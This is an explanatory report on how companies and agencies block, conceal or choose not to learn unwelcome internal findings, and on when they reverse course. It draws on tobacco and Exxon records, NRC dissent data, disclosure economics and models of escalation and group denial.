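# How institutions suppress internal findings that prove correct, and when they reverse course

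## What counts as suppressing a finding

Organisations that make or regulate risky things test them, and some of the results are unwelcome. People in companies, government agencies and research institutes have at times hidden such results, kept them from managers who were about to make a decision, or arranged not to obtain them at all. Some of those results later proved correct, and some of the organisations later changed course. Sociologists, organisation scholars and researchers who study intelligence failures use overlapping terms for this, so an invented case helps to define them.

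Suppose a company is a week away from launching a portable heater. It has paid for the advertising and shipped the first units to shops. A test engineer runs twenty heaters overnight and finds that the switch that should cut the power when the casing overheats has stuck in two of them. Her result is an *internal finding*, which is a result, measurement or reasoned technical warning that someone produces inside an organisation. The launch is a *commitment*, which is a product, plan, deadline or public position that the organisation would lose something by abandoning.

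Her manager might drop the result from the slides for the launch meeting because a delay would count against him. This is *blocking*, keeping an existing finding from the people who make the decision. Or the executives might hear the result, launch anyway, and tell the shops and the safety regulator that testing went well. This is *concealment*, withholding a known finding from people outside the organisation. The engineer might also ask for two hundred more heaters to learn how common the fault is, and an executive who would rather not have the answer on file might refuse. This is *strategic ignorance*, choosing not to run, record or finish an inquiry because its result could be damaging to know. *Suppression* covers all three, and means keeping a finding from the people who would act on it because it conflicts with a commitment.

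An *override* is a decision against a finding that the decision-makers have heard. Executives who listen to an engineer, judge the risk small and launch have overridden her, even if they hid nothing. Overriding a finding gives people a motive to conceal it afterwards, so the two often occur together, but they call for different remedies. Engineers' objections to launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold of January 1986 never reached the officials with the final say, so a better reporting line might have helped at NASA. It would have made little difference at OpenAI, which released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after hearing from some of its testers that the model felt slightly off.

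Now suppose the heaters go on sale, and by spring customers are returning scorched ones. The returns are a *vindication* of the finding, meaning later evidence that it was correct, whether or not the company admits it. If the company recalls the heaters or redesigns the switch, that is a *reversal*, meaning a change of action, public position or rule that brings the organisation into line with the earlier finding. Either can happen without the other. A company can settle claims for years and keep selling the product, or it can postpone a launch because of a reported fault that turns out to come from a badly wired test bench.

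Strategic ignorance is probably the hardest of these to recognise, since there may be no document to find. *The logic of strategic ignorance* (McGoey, 2012) treats ignorance as an asset that institutions can use, disputing the usual view that knowledge brings power and ignorance obstructs it. McGoey's definition, which *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations* (Van Portfliet and Fanchini, 2023) takes up, includes "deliberate insulation from unsettling information" and the use of unknowns to deny liability after a disaster. *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* (Alvesson, 2022) separates ignorance that leaders direct, as in the tobacco companies, from a looser kind in which people, with no single intent, ignore cues that might have made them think harder. This report counts ignorance as suppression only when somebody chooses it, because otherwise nearly every large organisation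 would count as suppressing something.

### How people suppress data, and why

In real cases, suppression takes many more forms than a missing slide. The sociologist Brian Martin's *Suppressing Research Data* (1999) catalogues a broad range of methods and sorts them by what they do to the data.

| Point of attack | What the suppressor does | A case from Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Withholds funding, or presses researchers not to start | Tobacco, asbestos and drug companies have a stake in leaving some questions about cancer unstudied |
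| Control | Keeps the result secret, sometimes along with the fact that anyone did the research, or destroys it | Manufacturers kept some of their own studies of toxic chemicals secret |
| Dissemination | Ignores requests, threatens to sue, or sets a high price on the data | A mining company threatened a defamation suit if a student published her thesis on its environmental impact |
| Distortion | Edits the report, selects the favourable results, or discredits the data | Critics alleged that a Western Australian government department cut unwelcome findings from forestry papers; the official reply was that this was peer review |

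Attacks on researchers can suppress findings at all four points. John Coulter ran a laboratory at an Adelaide medical institute that tested whether substances caused mutations. In 1980 he found that a chemical the institute used for sterilising was mutagenic, and he gave his preliminary report to the workers who handled it as well as to the director. He later lost his post and the laboratory closed. The order of events suggests a link but doesn't prove one. Whatever the motive, the closure ended the work in progress, and colleagues who see this happen may avoid similar questions. Martin thought that many researchers don't need to see a colleague punished, because they already anticipate what their superiors will object to and write accordingly. Such self-censorship is hard to study because it leaves almost no trace.

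Martin considered several explanations for suppression and found most of them useful. Much writing on science treats suppression as an anomaly or doesn't mention it, which explains nothing but is a reminder to consider innocent explanations. Individual psychology can explain why a scholar hides data to protect a favourite theory or a claim to priority, but it explains little when secrecy is the policy of a whole organisation. In those cases, Martin preferred to ask who would gain or lose if the data came out. The weakness of this approach is that the analyst has to decide what the interests are and can usually find some. Shared beliefs also matter, since researchers trained in one set of assumptions may dismiss an odd result in good faith. Martin also pointed to bureaucracy itself. People at the top of a hierarchy keep their power partly by controlling information, so we should expect some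 pressure towards secrecy in any large organisation.

### Where suppression ends

Martin's definition of direct suppression has two conditions. Someone must act against the norms of research practice to prevent, withhold, block or distort data, and they must have a stake in the outcome, whether in money, career, bureaucratic position or ideology. They need not be conscious of doing it. Martin deliberately left "norms" vague, so whether something counts as suppression can depend on whose norms are applied. Censorship is the norm inside a military laboratory, so it isn't suppression by the laboratory's own standards, but a university scientist would say it is. Asking who needed the finding, and why they did not get it, avoids some of this problem.

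A heater company that keeps all its test data confidential, good and bad, so that rivals cannot copy its designs is lawfully protecting a trade secret. It suppresses nothing so long as the people exposed to a hazard, or the regulator acting for them, learn of the hazard. But secrecy that tightens as the content becomes more embarrassing, rather than more dangerous, is suspicious even where the law permits it. The US Atomic Energy Commission published a book full of technical information about nuclear weapons in 1962, yet, as Martin noted, the American military kept secrets about what its weapons tests did to people's health. Motives can also be mixed. A medical researcher who withholds patients' details may be protecting their privacy and hiding questionable work at the same time.

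In honest scientific disagreement, the dissenter gets a hearing and an answer, so losing the argument does not count as suppression. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's civilian reactors, has a formal channel for staff who think an established agency position is wrong. NRC (2014) counted 28 filings through this channel since 2004, of which 24 had led to a decision. Nine of the twelve filers still at the agency answered a survey. All nine said that management had heard their views, and seven said that the process had added value to the final decision. But people who filed and stayed are the most likely to think well of the process, and other staff with findings may never have filed. In a survey of the whole agency, 18% of staff worried that using the process could affect their careers, and another 46% were unsure.

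The case of the epidemiologist Thomas Mancuso does count as suppression, at least as Martin tells it. The Atomic Energy Commission had funded Mancuso's study of the health effects of low-level radiation since 1965. In 1974 the commission pressed him to repudiate another researcher's claim that cancer had increased among workers at its Hanford site, and he refused. The commission then arranged a review of his study. Four of the six reviewers supported him, but the commission still moved the study to a private laboratory and put it under one of the critical reviewers, a former commission employee. Funders may end a study on its merits, but this decision went against the commission's own peer review.

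Publication bias is the tendency of journals to accept some kinds of result more readily than others of equal quality. Martin listed it among the methods of suppression because it distorts the results for anyone who later pools the published studies. The narrower definition here excludes the ordinary form, in which an editor finds a null result dull, because the editor has no product or plan to protect. It does cover a company that submits only its favourable trials, since the company has such an interest.

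The remaining case is simple error, such as an unread email, a mislabelled file or a test that nobody understood. Martin excluded neglect and incompetence from the start, but from outside they can look just like suppression. He suggested looking for a double standard (threatening results are treated differently from harmless ones), for timing (a reprimand soon after an embarrassing disclosure) and for a pattern of earlier cases in the same organisation or field. These signs are grounds for suspicion, but Martin thought that nobody can definitively prove suppression, since almost nobody admits to it.

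### The warnings nobody remembers

A finding can be suppressed even if it is wrong. Martin made the same point about his own material, which included pesticide and radiation studies as well as a defamation suit that inhibited discussion of a theory that AIDS came from contaminated polio vaccines. Later genetic evidence refuted that theory.

Famous cases cannot show how often internal warnings are right, because they are mostly cases in which the warning was correct. A warning that comes true gets an inquiry and perhaps a book, while one that proves false ends up in a closed file, and historians do not study launches that went fine despite an engineer's opposition. Chan (2014), in *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, first published in 1979, made a similar complaint about research on governments that missed signs of a coming threat. Chan argued that retrospective case studies carry important biases,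 and that one cannot judge forecasts by accuracy alone, without considering the policy setting in which officials use them.

A better source would be a register of every warning, right or wrong. The closest thing to one may be the NRC's files. For the NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), a panel of managers and one union representative read all 47 formal dissents that the agency had received and processed since 1994. The panel picked 16 as candidates for recognition, then decided that three were not significant enough. Of the other 13 filers, six had already received adequate recognition and seven had not. Two of those seven had changed and improved regulatory decisions. So the panel thought that 13 of the 47 dissents, about 28%, made a contribution worth rewarding. That figure measures usefulness as judged mostly by managers, so it may include dissents that were useful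 but mistaken and leave out some that were correct but ignored.

Even this register is incomplete. In an internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) pointed out that the agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year and cannot count the disagreements that staff settle in conversation. If staff settle the easy, clearly correct objections that way, the formal files over-represent objections that are doubtful or hard to resolve.

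Corporate hotlines provide much larger samples, but they are less relevant because most reports concern conduct rather than test results. NAVEX, which sells reporting systems to companies, reported that investigators substantiated 44% of internal reports in 2025, with rates of 83% for imminent threats to people, animals or property and 16% for complaints of retaliation. The rate also depends on who investigates. ASIC (2025), the Australian companies regulator, found that it varied widely between companies. There seems to be no good estimate of how often internal technical warnings are correct.

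### When overriding a warning is right

A decision-maker can often manage without a precise estimate of how many warnings are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 warnings are correct, and the decision-maker cannot tell which. Heeding a warning costs $10 million in delay and repairs, correct or not, and prevents any loss. Ignoring a warning costs $1 billion if it is correct and nothing if it is false. Heeding all of them would then cost $10 billion, while ignoring all of them would cost $50 billion, five times as much, even though 95% of the warnings are false.

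Let *p* be the probability that a warning is correct, *L* the loss from ignoring a correct one, and *C* the cost of heeding it. The expected loss from ignoring the warning is *pL*, so the decision-maker should heed it when *pL* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*L*. In the example, *C*/*L* is 1%, so the decision-maker should heed a warning with a 5% chance of being correct. A large enough change in any one of the three numbers would reverse that decision.

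| Change | Correct warnings per 1,000 | Cost of heeding one | Loss from ignoring a correct one | Heed all | Ignore all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | $10 million | $1 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Heeding costs more | 50 | $100 million | $1 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| Fewer are correct | 5 | $10 million | $1 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| The loss is smaller | 50 | $10 million | $100 million | $10 billion | $5 billion |

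A decision to override a warning can be reasonable even if the warning proves correct. It should be judged by what the decision-makers could have known and what each choice would have cost at the time. Suppose a company receives 1,000 warnings and cannot tell which are correct. Heeding each one would cost $100 million, or $100 billion in total, while overriding them all would lead to 50 losses of $1 billion each, or $50 billion in total. Overriding them all is therefore the better policy. Yet an inquiry into any of the 50 losses would find an engineer who was right and executives who went ahead regardless, and most readers of its report would wrongly conclude that the executives had decided badly.

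The 5% is only a starting point, though. Two stuck switches out of twenty is evidence about this heater, and an executive who sees it should move *p* well away from the average for warnings in general. If a manager deletes the slide, the executive can't make that adjustment and in effect sets *p* at zero.

The costs may also fall on different people. Suppose the company pays the whole $10 million for heeding a warning but expects to bear only a fraction *s* of any loss, with customers bearing the rest. Heeding the warning then saves it money only if *psL* > *C*, or, with the original numbers, if *s* exceeds 20%. Below that share, the company saves money by overriding warnings that society as a whole would want it to heed.

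Decision-makers can usually check a warning before deciding whether to heed it. If a perfect test costs $1 million per warning, testing all 1,000 costs $1 billion and heeding the 50 correct ones costs another $500 million. The total is $1.5 billion, against $10 billion for heeding every warning untested. If the test errs 10% of the time in each direction, the total rises to $7.4 billion, which is still less than $10 billion. At 20% it rises to $13.3 billion, and the company would do better to skip the test and heed every warning. Reducing the cost of checks is therefore worth some effort, and Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) describes how the NRC revised its process to try to cut the time each dissent takes. The executive who refused the engineer her two hundred heaters might have had a sound reason, such as a test too unreliable to be worth running,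 but cost is a hard explanation to accept if a cheap and accurate test was available.

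## Hiding bad results from outsiders

Suppose the executive had approved the test of two hundred more heaters, and the switch had stuck in twenty of them. Customers would want to know this. The company could publish the result and lose sales, or say nothing and hope that buyers who have heard no bad news still think well enough of the heater to buy it. Whether silence is profitable depends largely on what buyers conclude from it. Economists have worked this out fairly exactly, and they began by showing that under certain conditions a company gains nothing by staying silent.

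### Why silence ought to fail

The American economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made the argument in separate papers in 1981. An imaginary market with many heater companies illustrates it. Each company has tested its heater and has a quality score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. Buyers know that every company has a score, and they pay in proportion to the quality they expect. A company can publish its score or withhold it, but it cannot publish a false one, because buyers can check.

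If every company is silent, buyers know only that the average score is 0.5, so they treat every heater as a 0.5. A company that scored 0.8 loses by this and publishes, and so does every other company above 0.5. Buyers can follow this reasoning, so they conclude that the companies still silent scored between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. A company that scored 0.4 gained from silence when buyers assumed 0.5, but it loses when they assume 0.25, so it publishes as well. The silent companies then average 0.125, and the better half of them publish. After ten rounds, buyers assume that a silent company's heater scored below 0.001. Economists call this process *unravelling*. The rounds are steps in the reasoning, so in principle the whole process can happen at once.

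A shorter proof starts by supposing that all the companies with scores below some cut-off *t* keep quiet, and that this arrangement is stable. Buyers would value a silent company's heater at the average of the hidden scores, which is *t*/2. But a company with a score just under *t* could nearly double its price by publishing, so the arrangement is not stable unless *t* is zero. Only the company with the worst possible score has nothing to gain from publishing. The equal spread of scores makes the arithmetic easy, but the argument works without it, because the average of any group of differing scores is lower than the best score in the group.

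If this described real markets, nobody would need a law to make companies disclose hazards. Companies do hide bad results, so at least one of the argument's premises must often be false:

- Buyers know that the company has a result.
- The company can prove what the result is, and cannot pass off a false one.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Buyers notice the silence and draw the right conclusion from it.
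- Buyers agree on which results are good, and the company always wants them to think its product better.

When publishing has a small cost, few companies hide their scores. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia analysed this case in 1983. If publishing costs *c*, a company with the cut-off score *t* gets *t* − *c* by publishing and *t*/2 by keeping quiet. It is indifferent between the two, so *t* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.05, only the worst tenth of companies hide their scores. Whether buyers know about the test matters much more than a small publishing cost.

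### When outsiders do not know about the test

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) sought to explain why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Part of his explanation was that investors may not know whether a manager has any information to release, so a silent manager may simply have none.

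In the heater market, suppose each company has a test result with probability *p*. Buyers know *p* but not which companies have tested, and a company without a result cannot prove that it has none. Let *t* be the value that buyers put on a silent company's heater. A company does better by publishing a score above *t* and hiding one below it, so *t* is also the cut-off for hiding.

The silent companies are then a mixture. Those with no result make up 1 − *p* of the market, and their heaters average 1/2. Those hiding a result make up *pt* of the market, and their heaters average *t*/2. The buyers' valuation has to equal the average over the whole mixture:

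*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

Multiplying out gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution of this equation simplifies to

*t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

| Chance that a company has a result (*p*) | Companies hide scores below (*t*) | Share of all companies hiding a result | Share of silent companies hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 12% | 13% |
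| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

Companies can therefore hide bad results when buyers don't know whether a test exists. If half of the companies have tested, a company whose heater scored 0 can say nothing and sell it as if it had scored 0.41. Hiding declines slowly as buyers become more certain that companies have results. Even when buyers are 90% sure that any given company has one, about a quarter of the companies with results hide them.

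More testing can at first lead more companies to hide results. When the share of companies with results rises from a half to three-quarters, the share of all companies hiding a result rises from 21% to 25%, because the number of bad results grows faster than buyers' suspicion. Hiding becomes less common once more than three-quarters of companies have results.

Buyers in this model are right on average, so companies with bad scores gain at the expense of companies that have not tested. An untested heater is worth 0.5 on average, but when *p* is 0.5 it sells as if it were worth 0.41. Untested companies would benefit from an outside record of who has begun a test, as public registers of clinical trials roughly provide. Buyers pay a fair price but still can't tell a heater with a known fault from an untested one, which matters for their safety if they leave it on overnight.

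Dye was writing about information that does not affect a firm's future earnings. A sticking safety switch does affect them, since publishing the result may force a recall. This gives companies another reason to hide the result, so the table probably understates how often they would hide a hazard.

A penalty works in the opposite direction. Let *k* be the expected penalty for hiding a result, which is the chance of getting caught times the size of the fine. A company then hides its result only if the score is below the value of silence minus *k*. With *p* at 0.5, an expected penalty of 0.1 lowers the cut-off from 0.41 to 0.32. The expected penalty has to reach 0.5, the value of the average heater, to end hiding altogether. If nobody hid anything, buyers would assume a silent company hadn't tested its heater and would value it at 0.5, so a company with a score of 0 could gain 0.5 by keeping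 quiet. Few penalties are likely to be both that large and that certain. If the harm takes thirty years to appear, the executives who chose silence may have retired before anyone sues.

Outsiders also learn from other sources, such as journalists and independent scientists. Guttman and Kremer (2024) modelled a manager who must decide whether to disclose before learning what outside news will report. The news may be real or fake, and it is more likely to be accurate when the manager is informed too. In their model, an informed manager always discloses very good results, never discloses very bad ones, and randomises in between, rather than following a single cut-off. The worst results therefore stay hidden unless the outside news reveals them.

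### What people make of silence

Buyers in these models are very good at inferring what silence means. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether real people are. One participant, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second participant, the receiver, or withhold it, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, so a sender with a low number had the same motive to withhold it as a company with a bad test result.

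Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen. Receivers knew that the sender had a number, so the unravelling argument applies in full. Under that argument, senders should have shown every number from 2 upwards, and receivers should have guessed 1 when shown nothing. If senders withhold only 1s and 2s, the best estimate of a withheld number is 1.5, but a receiver who reads nothing into silence would guess 3, which benefits the sender.

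How much the senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. This is fairly direct evidence that people hide bad news because they think, correctly, that hiding it will work.

It doesn't take many credulous buyers to stop the unravelling. In the earlier heater market, every company has a score and everyone knows it. If a fraction *n* of buyers treat silence as no news and value a silent company's heater at 0.5, a company that cares about the average valuation across all buyers hides scores below *n*/(1 + *n*). That cut-off is 0.2 when a quarter of buyers are credulous and 0.33 when half are. The cut-off is also 0.33 in a market of perfectly shrewd buyers who are only 75% sure that a company has tested.

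Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Experimenters can tell receivers the true number after every round, and receivers can learn from that, but most customers get no such feedback. The owner of a heater finds out what the company's silence meant only if the switch sticks, and a smoker may wait decades. A guessing game for small sums also differs from a decision about a dangerous product. People may be warier when their health is at stake, but they would still have to know that there was something to ask about.

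### What the tobacco companies knew

Much of the evidence about tobacco comes from the companies' own files, which a leak and a series of lawsuits brought into public archives in the 1990s. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954 Reynolds and other manufacturers placed an advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, in some 400 newspapers. They said that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and that they believed their products did not injure health.

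The industry's scientists grew more certain over the next few years. Three researchers from the British industry toured American laboratories in 1958 and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. By 1961 Helmut Wakeham, who ran research at Philip Morris, had told his superiors which classes of compound in cigarette smoke contained carcinogens. In public, the companies kept calling the matter unsettled. A 1969 document from Brown & Williamson, another manufacturer, used the phrase "Doubt is our product" to describe the strategy.

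In 1950, epidemiologists in Britain and the United States published large studies linking smoking to lung cancer, so outsiders did not depend on the tobacco companies for this evidence. The main thing the companies hid was that their own people found such evidence convincing.

Brown & Williamson knew that nicotine was addictive well before the public did. In July 1963 its general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. The US Surgeon General's advisory committee was then preparing its first report on smoking, and the company did not share its nicotine research with the committee. The committee's report, published in January 1964, called smoking a habituation rather than an addiction. A Surgeon General's report did not classify nicotine as addictive until 1988.

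By the early 1980s, Victor DeNoble, a psychologist in Philip Morris's laboratories, had found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, which researchers treat as a sign that a drug may be addictive. A journal accepted his paper, but the company had him withdraw it, and in 1984 it closed his laboratory. Much as in Dye's case, few outsiders knew the experiments existed, so hardly anyone could ask why Philip Morris had published nothing about them. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a congressional committee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

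The tobacco companies denied defrauding the public. Gladys Kessler, a federal judge, ruled in 2006 that they had deceived the public for decades about the health effects of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009. By then Philip Morris, the largest of the companies, had publicly accepted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive.

### What Exxon's scientists predicted

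Critics often compare Exxon's case to tobacco's, and the two are similar in some respects, but Exxon's is harder to classify. In 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, privately told the company's management committee that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. The company then built a serious climate research programme. In 2023 Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked the accuracy of its forecasts in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*.

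Supran and colleagues went through 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists and found 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the rest from other researchers. Supran's team compared each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2019 at the latest. They called a projection accurate if statistical and modelling uncertainty could explain the gap between predicted and observed warming, at the 95% level.

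By this test, 10 of the 16 projections were accurate, or 63%. Several of the projections were high and low scenarios of the same forecast. When Supran and colleagues counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 were accurate, or 83%. When they also allowed for differences between the carbon dioxide levels the scientists had assumed and the levels that actually occurred, 75% were accurate by either count. The projected warming averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Exxon Mobil publicly denied global warming for years but quietly predicted it* (2023) put the observed rate since 1981 at 0.18°C per decade, citing NASA.

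The pass rate favors vague forecasts, since a projection with wide error bars passes more easily. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%. The company's projections averaged 67%, although the earliest, from 1977, overestimated the warming. Eighteen academic and government projections from the same era averaged 69%. So Exxon's scientists forecast warming about as well as other climate scientists of the time, and had no knowledge that the rest of the field lacked.

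In public, company executives took a different line, as Supran and colleagues documented.

| Subject | Findings of company scientists | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Climate models | A 1982 model implied that 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would bring 1.3°C more warming than 450 | Rex Tillerson, chief executive, in 2015: "the models simply are not that good" |
| When people could detect human-caused warming | Ten internal reports and one paper from 1979–1985 pointed to about 2000, give or take five years | A 2004 statement that scientific uncertainties still limited objective measurement of the human role |
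| Global cooling | Black's 1977 briefing pointed to warming that would override any natural cooling | A 2001 press release recalled that people in the 1970s had worried about cooling |
| How much carbon the world could burn | Five studies from 1982–2005 gave limits consistent with recent estimates for 2°C of warming | Supran and colleagues knew of no warning to investors, consumers or the public |

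An internal memo of 1988 recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty". The uncertainty was real and fair to mention, but the company's own scientists had not emphasized it to any unusual degree. Their projections had an uncertainty of about 21%, compared with 16% for independent ones, and that range excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming. The Los Angeles Times dated the company's public acceptance of human-caused climate change to 2007, but Supran and colleagues quoted a page of its website from that year on which the company still called it "very difficult to determine objectively" how far humans were responsible for recent changes.

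ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. In *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be*, Borenstein and Bussewitz (2023) quoted company spokesman Todd Spitler as saying that those who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions". He said that the company's understanding had developed along with the wider scientific community's, and that four decades of research had produced more than 150 papers, 50 of them peer-reviewed. He also said that critics had recast well-intended internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign.

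The publication record partly supports the reply, since five of the 12 documents containing projections were peer-reviewed papers that anyone following the literature could have read. The other seven were internal memos from 1977 to 1985, and the company marked a 1982 briefing as proprietary and for authorised use only. The reply also does not explain why Lee Raymond, then chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models" or "sheer speculation" when his own scientists had been publishing such projections since 1985.

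Supran and Oreskes are not neutral, since both have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their fossil fuel shares. They disclose this in the paper, and the documents they used are in public archives, so others can repeat the calculations. A more serious limitation is that the only internal documents they could analyse were those that had become public, and nobody outside the company can say how typical those are.

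Exxon concealed less than Philip Morris did about nicotine, because the science in its internal memos was broadly the same as the science in the journals. Its public statements probably mattered more than what it withheld. The unravelling argument depends on companies being unable to make false claims, but readers of Exxon's advertisements could not compare them with its internal briefings. If a large oil company had announced in 1985 that its own models showed dangerous warming, it might have persuaded people whom academic papers did not reach. No one knows how much difference that would have made to climate policy.

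Dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued ExxonMobil and other oil companies. Many of the suits allege deception about climate change, which the companies deny. In 2019, a New York judge dismissed one suit that accused ExxonMobil of misleading shareholders about climate risks. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal by ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy in a case that Boulder, Colorado, brought (Fortune, 2026). The companies argue that emissions are a national issue, so the justices could settle the appeal without deciding what Exxon knew or whether it misled anyone.

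## Leaders who discount results that threaten their plans

Leaders can suppress a finding without saying anything they believe to be false. Suppose the executive at the heater company hears that the switch stuck in twenty of two hundred heaters. He has spent a year on the launch, and after some thought he decides that the test bench must have been faulty. He tells the board that testing found nothing serious. He has suppressed the finding as well as overridden it, because the board might have read the evidence differently if he had shared it.

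Psychologists have mostly studied this as a problem of individuals who can't abandon a decision. The economist Roland Bénabou has modelled how it can spread through a group.

### Defending an earlier decision

*Escalation of commitment* is the tendency to put more into a course of action after it has gone badly. In the first well-known experiment on it, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a company executive. Half chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research, and the other half read that someone else had chosen. Each student then learned that the chosen division had since done either well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two.

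The students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave between $8 million and $10 million. Students who had inherited a failure saw the same figures, so the bad results alone can't explain the difference. Staw thought people were trying to justify their first decision.

Later attempts to repeat the result have gone less well. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran a version with 365 people and found no escalation; participants put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one other attempt, with mixed results. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025),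 reported partial support. The effect of responsibility is probably real in some settings, but it looks less dependable than Staw's averages suggest.

Better evidence comes from commercial lending, where real money is at stake. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that lenders escalated their commitment to borrowers less when the bank monitored them more closely or gave the decision to someone else. But some lenders resisted lowering a borrower's risk rating when a lower rating would bring in the bank's overseers, and they then committed more to the same borrowers. The rating was the bank's own finding about the loan, so these lenders were keeping bad news out of the system that was supposed to act on it. Another remedy, making people account for their decisions, has less support from laboratory research. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a failed replication.

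Carrying on can also be the right decision. Suppose the heater company has spent $8 million on a factory that needs another $4 million and will then bring in $6 million. The company would lose $6 million overall by finishing the factory and $8 million by abandoning it. A manager may also have chosen a division because he knew something good about it, so one bad year should change his mind less than it would a newcomer's. Staw's experiment doesn't fully rule this out, since some of the students who inherited a division might have preferred the other one.

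Persistence can also benefit a leader personally. In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) report three experiments with 3,888 participants, in which people placed more trust in decision-makers who escalated their commitment. A leader who expects this trust has a reason to continue even if he privately accepts the bad news.

Many leaders probably don't accept results that threaten their plans, because a fatal problem can look like an ordinary one from inside a project. In CBS Executive Education's *The most expensive mistake is not the error, but continuing it*, Kristina Dahlin of Copenhagen Business School pointed out that people running large projects expect problems and treat them as manageable. In one case, staff had warned repeatedly of flaws in a hospital IT system, but the organisation took eight years to abandon it, at a cost of over 3.5 billion Danish kroner. In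 another, a company dropped a costly industrial project only after its leader retired, which fits McNamara and colleagues' findings on changing the decision-maker.

### How denial spreads through a group

Staw's students decided alone, but most leaders have colleagues who have heard the same bad news. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models a group of people working on a shared project. They all get the same news, so nobody is copying a colleague who might know more. Each person then accepts the news or explains it away, perhaps unconsciously, and decides whether to push ahead.

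People in the model care about how the project turns out and how they feel while they wait. If they accept bad news, they live with dread, so explaining it away gives them some hope but leads to worse decisions. The model also assumes that people know their own habits, so someone who always dismisses bad news can't take much comfort from remembering only good news, and is no more confident than before the news arrived.

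A numerical example shows how one person's denial can encourage another's. Five managers have a project that is 90% likely to be sound. If it is sound, each manager who pushes ahead adds 2 points to each of the five managers' final payoffs, including his own. If it is flawed, each manager who pushes ahead subtracts 2 points from each payoff instead. Either way, a manager who pushes ahead loses 1 point for the effort. While they wait for the outcome, managers feel a quarter point of pleasure for every point they expect to gain and a quarter point of dread for every point they expect to lose.

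Now the managers learn that the project is flawed. A manager who denies this will push ahead, losing 1 point in effort and 2 points in damage to his own payoff. He loses these 3 points whatever his colleagues do, but how much better denial makes him feel depends on them.

If the other four accept the news, they stop. A manager who also accepts it expects no loss and feels no dread. If he denies it, he again thinks the project is 90% likely to be sound and expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8 points, which gives him 2.2 points of pleasure. That is less than the 3 points he loses by denying the news, so he accepts it.

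If the other four deny the news, they push ahead and he loses 8 points. Accepting the news would then mean 2 points of dread. If he also denies it, he expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points and feels 2 points of pleasure. This 4-point improvement is more than he loses by denying the news, so he denies it too.

| What the other four managers do | His total if he accepts the news | His total if he denies it |
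|---|---|---|
| Accept it and stop | 0 | −0.8 |
| Deny it and push ahead | −10 | −9 |

The same five people could therefore settle into either accepting bad news or denying it. Each ends up with 0 if they all accept it and −9 if they all deny it. When the others deny it, none of them can do better by accepting it alone.

In the general version, θ<sub>H</sub> and θ<sub>L</sub> are what each person receives if everyone pushes ahead with a sound or a flawed project, which here are 10 and −10. The chance of good news is *q*, and the share of a person's payoff that depends on colleagues' actions is 1 − α, here 0.8. One person's denial makes denial more attractive to the others when θ<sub>L</sub> is negative, meaning that pushing ahead with a flawed project does harm. If θ<sub>L</sub> is positive, colleagues' misplaced enthusiasm still brings in some money, which makes the disappointment easier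 to accept. Both habits can sustain themselves if

(1 − *q*)(θ<sub>H</sub> − θ<sub>L</sub>) < (1 − α)(−θ<sub>L</sub>)

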